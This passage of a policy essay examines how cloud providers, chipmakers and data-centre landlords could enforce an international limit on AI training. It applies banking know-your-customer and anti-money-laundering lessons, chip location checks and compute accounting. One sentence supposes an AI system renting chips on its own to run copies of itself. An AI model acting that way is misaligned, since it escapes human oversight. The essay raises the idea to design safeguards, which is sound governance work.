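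Investigators also value the reports. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21 per cent in 2018. When GAO asked law enforcement agencies about such a change, they generally worried that they would lose intelligence and that their investigations would suffer. But the agencies don't pay for the information, so they have little reason to ask for less of it.

The deterrence argument is right that interception figures leave out laundering that was never attempted, but it is hard to test. If banks deterred a great deal of laundering, its volume should have fallen as enforcement tightened. The American estimates Takáts collected stayed roughly flat from the mid-1990s, although they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The evidence fits a system that makes laundering more expensive and sometimes helps catch launderers, but seldom stops the money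 from being laundered.

### Reporting too much

Banks that neglect these duties can face large penalties. In October 2024 TD Bank and its parent company pleaded guilty to anti-money-laundering offences and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion in penalties, part of a $3.1 billion total, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*. Prosecutors said the bank had left about 92 per cent of its transaction volume out of its automated monitoring for six years. The total was about sixty times the $50 million that AmSouth Bank paid in 2004, in a case that was prominent at the time.

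A penalty of that size gives every other bank a reason to check its customers. It can also make the resulting reports worse. Takáts's model starts from a lopsided incentive, which is that the government fines banks for missing a launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer. A bank that has checked a transaction and found nothing unusual will still report it if

$$q \times i \times F > c$$

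where *q* is the chance that the transaction is laundering anyway, *i* the chance that the government would discover this without a report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing.

Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's check is right nine times in ten. It flags 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these, about one report in twelve is a real case. The other 8,920 transactions pass the check, including 10 that are laundering. If each report costs $50 to file and the government would discover one unreported case in twenty, a fine above $892,000 per discovered case makes it cheaper for the bank to report all 8,920 as well. Investigators then have 10,000 reports, of which one in a hundred is a real case, the same rate they would get by picking transactions at random.

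If the fine is too large, the bank reports customers indiscriminately, which Takáts calls crying wolf. If it is too small, the bank saves money by not checking at all. In this example, if each check costs $1, the fine must be at least about $14,000. Between the two limits, the bank checks everyone and reports selectively.

The model implies that the more harmful the offence, the lower the fine on the gatekeeper should be. A government that fears an offence will search harder for unreported cases, which raises *i*, so a smaller fine is enough to keep the bank attentive. If the government raises the fine as well, the bank may report everyone. This is awkward for an AI agreement, because a state that regarded unlicensed training as a catastrophe would be tempted both to search harder and to raise the fines on its cloud providers.

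Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the cost of filing and raise the upper limit to about $1.8 million. The state could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make each bank think before it files.

The American evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. Fines and reports rose steeply from the mid-1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were increasingly filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the attacks of September 2001 changed their priorities.

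Better-designed research from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data to track banks before and after inspections and compare them with other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure helps until it passes the upper limit. It suggests that inspections can make a gatekeeper report more without flooding investigators with useless reports.

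### Dropping whole groups of customers

A bank can also protect itself by refusing to serve anyone who might cause trouble. Suppose it earns $20,000 a year from a company that sends migrant workers' wages to their families abroad, and monitoring the account properly costs $12,000. If the account has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leading to a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty adds another $10,000, and the bank loses $2,000 a year by keeping a customer it has no reason to suspect. Working out which money-transfer companies are safer than average would cost still more, so the bank closes all their accounts.

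In 2013, Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis abroad relied on to send money home. Banks call such closures de-risking. The customers still need the service, and some will turn to informal networks that leave no proper paper trail, so investigators will know less about them than before.

The same fine can lead a bank both to report too much and to drop too many customers. The bank will keep a profitable customer and file extra reports on it, because reports cost little, and drop a customer whose fees don't cover the cost of monitoring it. Cloud providers facing similar fines might report their largest developers constantly while continuing to serve them, and refuse only the small ones.

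### From payments to training runs

About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN. Far fewer companies could supply a thousand connected accelerators, so a regulator could inspect each of them in the way that seems to have worked in Italy. The ten most active filers produced about 48 per cent of suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), but launderers can still use any of the others and so have more choice than an AI developer would.

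Gatekeepers are harder to punish when there are few of them. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large international audit firms from five to four, and companies cannot do without auditors. A government whose hospitals and ministries run on three hyperscalers would hesitate to ban one of them from renting out accelerators.

A large training run is also harder to hide than a payment. A transfer takes seconds and looks like millions of others, while the invented company's thousand chips run for a month, and the provider meters them for billing.

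Splitting the run between two providers would make it less conspicuous, just as launderers avoid notice by splitting cash into small deposits, known as smurfing. Banks can partly counter this tactic because American law lets them share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. FinCEN can also send the names of suspects to thousands of institutions at once. In 2025 it asked about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. Cloud providers could answer such requests too, but only if someone already suspected the customer and the customer had used a name that led back to it.

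Cloud providers compare least favourably with banks in telling good customers from bad ones. Banks have decades of convictions to learn from, and three deposits of $9,500 look odd because each falls just below the $10,000 US reporting threshold. A thousand accelerators running at full capacity for a month might be training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or simulating proteins, and the provider's usage data would look much the same in each case.

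In Takáts's model, if the check in the earlier example were right only six times in ten, one flagged case in 67 would be a real violation, instead of one in twelve. The fine at which the gatekeeper starts reporting everybody would drop from $892,000 to about $150,000, while the fine needed to make it check at all would rise from $14,000 to about $70,000. A penalty that made a bank report selectively could therefore make a cloud provider report every customer. A provider would do better to check definite facts, such as the customer's identity and whether it holds a licence, than to guess from metered usage what the chips are computing.

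## Which firms in the chip and cloud supply chain can stop a violation

Firms other than cloud providers could also check who a customer is and whether it holds a licence. An accelerator passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and most of them could refuse to pass it on.

### From the chip designer to the user

Nvidia designs its accelerators but relies on contract chipmakers (foundries), mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Server builders such as Super Micro and Dell install the chips in complete machines. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Others buy from resellers, mostly small firms around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow. The machines end up in data centres,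 where their owners use them or rent them out.

| Firm | What it can see | What it can refuse | Can it undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct buyers, and any end customers they declare | Sales, repairs, software support | Hardly, because delivered chips keep running |
| Foundry | The chip's design and the company that ordered it | Further production | No, it can only stop later batches |
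| Server builder | The buyer, the type of machine, the delivery address | The order, repairs | Hardly |
| Distributor | The reseller and the quantity | Stock | No |
| Reseller | The buyer, and sometimes the installation site | The sale | No |
| Data-centre operator | The tenant, its equipment, its power use | Space, power, cooling | Partly, by cutting the power, but a tenant that owns its machines can move them |
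| Cloud provider | The customer's account, chips, hours and usage | An account, a cluster, more hours | Partly, by stopping the run, but it cannot recover a copied model |
| User | Its own code, data and purpose | Nothing, as it is the possible violator | Only by deleting every copy of the model |

Firms near the start of the chain have great power but little information. TSMC could cripple a chip designer by refusing to manufacture its chips, but it can't withhold the thousand accelerators that will eventually reach the hypothetical company, because nobody knows at that stage where they will go.

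A reseller knows its buyer but may have little to lose. If the company buys its thousand chips for $30 million through a reseller that keeps 5 per cent, the reseller earns $1.5 million and can close down before the regulator arrives, which makes it as judgment-proof as its customer. Erich Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that shell companies in smuggling schemes disappear.

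Penalties are more promising for chip designers, server builders and large distributors, because there are few of them and they have assets. They would still need a reason to look beyond their direct customers, since US export law generally holds them responsible for a later resale only if they knew about it.

### Selling chips and renting them out

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares selling chips with renting out access to them by asking whether the supplier can control which country gets the computing power, who uses it, what they use it for, and whether they can keep using it. A seller can choose only the first country the chips go to and their first buyer, whereas a cloud provider could control all four throughout the rental.

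Small sales can also add up to a large cluster without any seller noticing. Ten buyers could each order a hundred accelerators, too few to raise concern, and later connect all thousand in one building. A cloud provider, by contrast, builds the network that connects its machines, so it knows which of them can work together.

A customer that expects to lose access can quickly copy its half-trained model. By a common rule of thumb, 10^24 FLOP is about right for training a model with 90 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 180 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about two and a half minutes. A provider that suspects a violation therefore has to freeze the customer's storage and outgoing connections as well as its processors, without warning.

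### Checking where a sold chip is

Location checks would let sellers learn something about their chips after delivery. In the method that Transformer describes, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

where *d* is the distance, *v* the speed of the signal and *t* the time for the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that should be in Johor, Malaysia, answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer proves less, because a congested network also delays chips that are where they should be.

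Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, but it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This gap is serious because smugglers typically divert chips in transit. If a chip never reports from its declared destination, the seller would still have a reason to investigate.

Nvidia already has a location-checking tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install a program on their servers that sends measurements to a service run by Nvidia. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026 and announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use it, namely neoclouds, which specialize in computing for AI. The tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, and Nvidia has promised to check customers' sites after delivery,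 according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalty for providers that don't comply.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill.

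An industry association that includes Nvidia called the act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The article adds that the act would accept site inspections and sworn declarations as alternatives to location signals, so its effect would depend heavily on the rules the Commerce Department writes.

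The act would help sellers find a diverted chip but wouldn't let them switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. That would give governments or sellers some of the control that cloud providers already have.

Meters inside the chip could also count its operations and stop it at a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes such meters as needing further research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for widespread deployment. Foreign buyers may distrust a chip that a company or government abroad could disable. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech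 to curb AI processor smuggling*.

Even a perfect location check wouldn't identify the user. A chip can stay in Johor while a developer in another country trains models on it over a network. Only the firm that runs the machine can find out who is using it.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for firms that supply computing power: securing, record-keeping, verifying and enforcing.

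**Securing** means protecting customers' models and data from theft. It matters to an AI agreement because someone who steals a licensed model gets its abilities without any training that a supplier could refuse to support. Heim and colleagues consider current measures good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers, but not expert groups with state backing.

**Record-keeping** is the easiest role, because providers already record chips and hours for billing. A customer can give a false name, but it can hardly falsify the number of accelerators it rented. The records need to include the cluster's speed as well as the total computation used. If the invented company splits its run between two providers, each sees only half the permitted total. But a thousand chips deliver about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, enough to cross the limit in a month. That speed gives a provider reason to ask whether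 the customer is also using another provider, though it doesn't prove that it is.

**Verifying** means checking both the customer and its work. Billing totals don't show whether a customer is training a model or simulating proteins, but finer measurements often do. Large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy, pass data between the chips in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one experiment, automated classifiers were 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten kinds of model.

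Heim and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to commercial clouds, because researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time could raise many false alerts. If 100 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are training runs, it would find 95 of them and wrongly flag 45 other jobs, so about a third of its alerts would be false. A customer that wants to hide a run could make the classifier less accurate by changing how the chips compute or communicate, though this would usually slow the run.

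A provider can't learn some facts from these measurements. Chips behave the same whether or not the model they train is licensed, so the provider has to ask for the licence. It also can't find out what data a customer used without looking at the customer's files. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas inside a processor, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but it is not yet ready.

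A cloud provider can enforce an agreement by refusing to start a run until the customer produces its licence, slowing a suspicious job during an investigation, or closing the account, as providers already do for other reasons. Providers usually can't block one model without interrupting the customer's other work, because they don't know which model each job involves. If a university runs forty research projects from one account, a provider that suspects one of them may have to interrupt all forty.

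Requiring the invented company to show its licence would be enough to stop it. The harder technical checks matter most when a customer has a licence for something else or says it isn't training a model.

### Developers that own their data centres

All four roles work best when the provider and the developer are separate companies, but at the frontier they are often the same company. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation accelerators in 2024 and Meta about 224,000. Both companies also develop AI models. Google relies heavily on accelerators it designs itself, so counts of Nvidia chips understate its capacity.

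Outsiders have trouble updating such figures because governments don't publish registers of who owns large clusters. A 2023 US executive order required companies to tell the government about clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing, so that the company couldn't escape them by claiming to have no customer. But the company would still be reporting on itself. If Google's cloud division refused to serve Google's own model developers, the chief executive over both groups could overrule the refusal.

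Such a developer still depends on outsiders for new equipment. A foundry or server builder could refuse to supply more, but the developer could keep using the chips it already has. A developer with 100,000 accelerators could still run a forbidden project on a thousand of them after losing all its suppliers. Heim and colleagues suggest supervising such developers directly through spot checks and licences for firms that own large clusters, and a whistleblower scheme where the provider and developer are closely tied.

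### Landlords that supply only a building and power

A smaller developer could also avoid cloud providers by buying its own chips and renting space for them. The landlord would know who signed the lease and how much electricity the machines used. The hypothetical company's cluster, running at one megawatt, would use 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, based on figures Ansari cites.

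A data center landlord would notice a power load of that size but couldn't tell whether it came from AI training or a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often a detector based on power use would raise false alarms. If the tenant is a cloud provider with a thousand customers, cutting the power to stop one would disconnect them all.

Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Some of these tenants may be renting out computing power to customers whom the landlord never meets. US rules from mid-November 2026 require overseas data centres that serve customers in certain countries to identify the end users. A landlord that doesn't run the machines would have to rely largely on its tenants for this information.

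A lighter duty would suit such landlords better. They could establish who owns the tenant, report unusually large power loads and let inspectors into the building. The main duty to identify users and stop runs would then fall on whoever operates the machines.

### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

Some suppliers have invested in the developers they would have to police. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Both investors also supply these developers with computing power. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because supplier and developer both profit from rapid progress in AI.

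A cloud provider's stake in a developer can easily be worth more to it than the fees the developer pays. Suppose that a provider owns 20 per cent of a developer, which pays it $50 million for a forbidden training run. If the resulting model raises the developer's value by $1 billion, the provider's shares gain $200 million. Coffee proposes capping penalties at a multiple of the revenue from the client, and a cap of three times revenue would limit the fine to $150 million. The provider would still profit even if the regulator were certain to catch it. A penalty for a provider that owns shares in its customer would therefore have to take the value of those shares into account.

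Ownership can also make a gatekeeper better informed. An investor may have a board seat or a right to see the developer's plans, which an ordinary cloud provider lacks. The investor could also lose its money if a regulator shut the developer down. For regulators to benefit from the investor's knowledge, the law would have to stop a provider from separating its investment and compliance staff so that the compliance staff could honestly claim ignorance. Heim and colleagues suggest requiring more independence between providers and developers, which might remove the motive to collude but would also remove some of this knowledge.

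Chip vendors have financial ties to their buyers too. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others until April 2032, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. If CoreWeave turned away a suspicious customer and couldn't find another, Nvidia might have to pay for the idle chips. CoreWeave would therefore lose less money by refusing the customer, but Nvidia would have less reason to encourage strict checks.

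A vendor that lends a buyer the money for its chips can gain more control over the buyer than an ordinary seller has. The loan contract could require the buyer to check its own customers, and might let the vendor repossess the chips if the buyer didn't. But the loan is repaid from the rent those customers pay, so the vendor may hesitate to use this power when the buyer's best customer is the one violating the agreement.

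### Efficient and openly released models

Suppliers of computing power can do less to enforce an agreement if developers can build dangerous models with little of it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways this is happening. Developers can make a smaller model more capable by having it work longer on each answer or by giving it tools and a memory, and they can compress a model to run on consumer hardware. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 if the model does enough extra computing when people use it.

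Training may also come to need less computing power. If the amount needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after four years the invented company would need only about 63 accelerators for a month instead of a thousand, and it could probably buy those second-hand. Openly released models are a more immediate problem, because anyone can download one and adapt it with far less computing power than it took to train.

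Heim and colleagues argue that new capabilities are likely to appear first in models that use a great deal of computing power. Efficiency gains also help the largest developers, who can apply them to bigger clusters. On this view, gatekeepers can delay the arrival of a dangerous capability even if they can't prevent it permanently. Running many copies of a model also takes a lot of chips, so cloud providers would keep some control over its use after training.

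This reply is persuasive for the most advanced models, but it doesn't help much with older ones. Ansari accepts limits on training as a first screen and argues that governments also need controls on how people use models. An agreement could lower its training limit as efficiency improved, but a limit of 10^23 FLOP would already cover a month's run on a hundred accelerators, which many lawful customers might rent. Gatekeepers would have to act before a model is openly released, because no supplier can recall the copies afterwards.

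## What a know-your-customer duty requires of a cloud provider

A cloud provider can stop a forbidden training run before there is a model to copy only if it knows who is renting its chips and how much computing each customer has used. Banks already have a know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out how the US government could place a similar duty on firms that rent out computing power. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the individual checks in more detail in their work on export controls for AI chips. They think the same checks could help monitor an international agreement on AI.

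### Which customers the duty covers

Most cloud customers want to host a website or store files. Egan and Heim would closely check only those whose total computing crosses a threshold, set at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of the day. In 2023 those were models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the duty would have covered only a handful of projects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a first ceiling. It proposes that experts lower the ceiling whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computing.

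A provider may not know in advance how much computing power a customer will use, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a customer computes at a steady rate and will cross the threshold after ninety days, the warnings come on days 45 and 72. The provider has eighteen days after the second warning to finish its checks, and must end the customer's access if it hasn't finished by then.

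Providers would usually find out earlier than this. A customer that wants to rent thousands of connected accelerators negotiates with a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers are either far below the threshold or well above it.

### Who the customer is and who owns it

Egan and Heim would have the provider collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would also collect the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of each owner and senior manager. The provider would then compare the answers with official registries. Egan and Heim add that requiring customers to be legal entities would help stop an AI system from renting chips on its own to run copies of itself.

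The relevant owners are the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, even through intermediate companies. Under the usual US definition, this means anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. Suppose one of the founders in the invented case starts a new company, gives four friends 24 per cent each and keeps 4 per cent. Nobody holds 25 per cent, so the provider can identify him as a beneficial owner only through the control test, perhaps by learning that he chooses the directors and approves all the spending.

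Intermediate companies in several countries make it much harder to identify a customer's owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would help. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using commercial software that searches corporate filings for links to companies on government restriction lists. Such software can miss a well-hidden owner if its data is incomplete or out of date.

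### What the customer says it is doing

The provider should also ask what the computing is for. In the version that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the customer declares its line of business, what work it plans to run and where. An outside auditor who knows the country then compares this declaration with company filings, annual reports and financial statements.

If the invented company claimed to be simulating proteins, the auditor might notice that it was registered as a software consultancy and employed no biologists. Founders who planned further ahead could buy a small drug-discovery firm and rent the cluster in its name, so that the declaration matched the records. Avellar and Grunewald think the method is probably useless against people who can set up or buy a convincing front company.

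### Counting the computing

Billing records let the provider check the size of a customer's project without relying on the customer's honesty. Avellar and Grunewald calculate this size as they do for the thousand-chip cluster, by multiplying the peak rate, the utilisation, the active seconds and the number of chips.

Take 758 Nvidia H100s, which is about the capacity above which a US rule of November 2026 restricts remote access by Chinese companies. An H100's peak rate is about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the number format most common in training, and ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs

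$$9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \times 758 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Each chip contributes about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP over the ninety days. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes about 3,250 chips. Renting them would cost $17.6 million at the price used earlier, $2.50 per chip per hour.

The provider knows the exact number of chips and hours but may have to estimate utilisation and the peak rate. If it can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it use a standard assumption or infer the figure from power use. Suppose it assumes 40 per cent and the customer achieves 50. The 758 chips then perform 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter more than the provider estimated. The peak rate depends on the number format, since an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the usual 16-bit ones.

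Other errors make a customer's training runs look larger than they are. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total compute use, including trials and revisions, may be two to four times what the training itself needs. A customer billed for 10^25 FLOP might have used only a quarter of that to train its model. A provider therefore has good reason to question a customer that crosses the threshold, but the crossing is weak evidence that the customer broke a limit on a single training run.

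Avellar and Grunewald propose that the provider add up all of a customer's jobs, compare the result with the chip-hours it billed, and report the totals twice a year. Auditors would check the totals. Reporting twice a year is too slow for enforcing a limit on training, because a ninety-day run could start and finish between two reports.

### A customer with several providers

Splitting a run between providers would also get around the early warnings. If the customer rents 650 H100s from each of five providers for ninety days, the 3,250 chips together perform 10^25 FLOP, but each provider counts only a fifth of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the 50 per cent warning.

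Splitting the work across five clusters would be awkward because the connections between them are slow, so Egan and Heim expect developers to prefer a single large cluster. But the customer could also rent all 3,250 chips from each of the five providers in turn, for eighteen days each, and each provider would again count only a fifth of the total.

Somebody therefore has to add the totals together. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform on which cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers would have to report customers who were still well below the threshold for this to work. If the reporting floor were 10^24 FLOP, a customer would have to use at least eleven providers to reach 10^25 without being reported. However, that floor corresponds to 325 H100s for ninety days, or about $1.8 million in rent, so providers would also report many more lawful customers.

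The providers would also have to recognize the same customer under different names. If five subsidiaries each open an account, the pool must combine the accounts by beneficial owner, so any mistake in the ownership check carries over into the total. The providers would also need to use the same assumptions about utilisation and number formats, and to report often enough for someone to intervene. Weekly reports would leave time to stop the customer that spends eighteen days with each provider, but half-yearly reports probably would not.

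Because cloud providers compete, US antitrust law may restrict what they can share with one another. Egan and Heim cite as an encouraging precedent US authorities' statement that a well-designed system for sharing cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two firms learn which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It works only if both firms recorded the customer in the same way, and someone still has to add up each shared customer's usage. Having every provider report to the regulator would be simpler, but the government would hold a list of nearly everyone doing large-scale computing.

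The law could also punish the customer for splitting a training run among providers. US law already makes it a crime to break up bank deposits to avoid a report. A similar offence for training runs would let prosecutors act without proving that any one provider had supplied too much computing power.

### Reporting, refusing and auditing

Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers report customers that match a profile set by the government. A customer might match it by appearing on a US restriction list, having no clear source of funds, or requesting far more computing power than the current leading models needed. Specific triggers like these should discourage the indiscriminate reporting seen in banking.

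Besides reporting a customer it can't identify and continuing to serve it, a provider can refuse to open an account, restrict or monitor one during its checks, or close one. The US government's 2024 proposal, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces, would have required each provider to write down when it would take each of these steps. Egan and Heim would also let the government order a provider to pause or end service. An AI agreement could give the provider less discretion by forbidding it to serve a customer above the threshold that can't show a licence.

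Providers may neglect these duties if nobody checks. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the main reporting law for banks, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers made more attempts to evade reporting.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit outside auditors to confirm that companies have identified their customers' owners, screened them against the lists and resolved any red flags (signs in a transaction that oblige the supplier to inquire). No such accreditation system exists yet. An audit can also miss customers that the company never reported, so for chip exports Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing the company's reports with export licences and shipping records.

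An auditor could check a cloud provider's reports of customer use by accounting for its chip-hours. A provider with 10,000 accelerators has 21.6 million chip-hours available over ninety days. If reported customers, the provider's own projects and idle time account for only 14.6 million, the missing 7 million would be about enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run. The provider could claim that the chips had been idle, but idle chips draw much less power, so the auditor could check that claim against the electricity bill.

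Avellar and Grunewald rate four of these methods as follows.

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checks of identity and ownership | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Outside audits of those checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
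| Auditing the computing provided to each customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A method rated "medium" gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated violator can get around it. A moderately resourced violator acting alone can defeat a method rated "low". The researchers based these ratings on judgment rather than tests, and the first two concern chip exporters. A cloud provider should do somewhat better with the first method, since it can repeat its checks for as long as the customer rents.

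### The American attempts

The United States has been trying to introduce a duty like this since before the current AI boom. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. Hackers had been renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes how the order followed the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, in which operators linked to Russia broke into US government networks. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but the effort stalled after industry objected.

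President Biden's October 2023 order on AI revived it and added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models. The department covered both orders in one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. It would have applied to every US provider of rented computing infrastructure, even for free trials, and required providers to make their foreign resellers check customers too. Providers would have collected foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and kept the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used.

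This proposal would need two large changes to serve an AI agreement. It would need a figure in FLOP, because it left the department to define a large model in later rules. It would also need to cover domestic customers, because a limit on everyone's training requires checks on them too, and the proposal exempted any customer whose beneficial owners were all American. If the invented company's founders were Americans, the provider would have had to establish that and could then have ignored the size of their training run.

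Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of that year, but none appears to have been issued. Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), lists the proposal as "processing consultation" since the day comments closed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the basis for the training reports, but left in place his own 2021 order on identity checks.

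In spring 2026, cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. The article describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This was discovered only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The November 2026 rule creates some indirect pressure because chip exporters are expected to keep records of know-your-customer checks by foreign data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

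### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers value cloud providers' promises not to look at their data, and critics worry that a KYC duty would turn providers into tools of surveillance. An article in Issues in Science and Technology gives the usual reply that the government would learn who the customers are without seeing their private content. It adds that banks carry out similar checks without putting their customers' finances under surveillance. Egan and Heim's proposal likewise needs only chip-hours and the type of cluster, which the provider knows from the order.

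The reply is convincing about the customer's code and data. The comparison with banks is less reassuring, because banks and other businesses send the US government more than 26 million reports a year, which a critic could reasonably call surveillance. The 2024 proposal would also have required providers to record the time and internet address of each login by a foreign customer, even one hosting a small website. A high computing threshold answers much of this objection by exempting ordinary customers, though pooled reporting would require a lower threshold.

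Commenters also asked whether the duty would conflict with European privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the law either did not protect the information or exempted this use of it. No court has ruled on that answer because the rule never took effect.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. The training reports in the 2024 proposal would have included the expected amount of computing, start and end dates, details of the model and any past security breaches. A rival could use them to estimate when a new model would be ready, and a hyperscaler that develops its own models would be collecting this information about its competitors. Allison and Triolo note that French AI experts warned President Macron that the plan could expose trade secrets and strengthen American dominance.

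As a remedy, Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected facts with each other. A French company renting chips from Amazon would send the details to the French government, and Amazon would only confirm that the company had reported. This protects the company's plans from the US government, which must then trust the French government to read the report and act on it.

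### Costs and customers who leave

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC requirements costly, ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale and especially burdensome for small businesses. The complaint about cost has some support from banking, where US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, according to a source Egan and Heim cite. The 2024 proposal would also have covered many companies besides the hyperscalers. Most members of the trade group i2Coalition are small or medium-sized businesses (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024).

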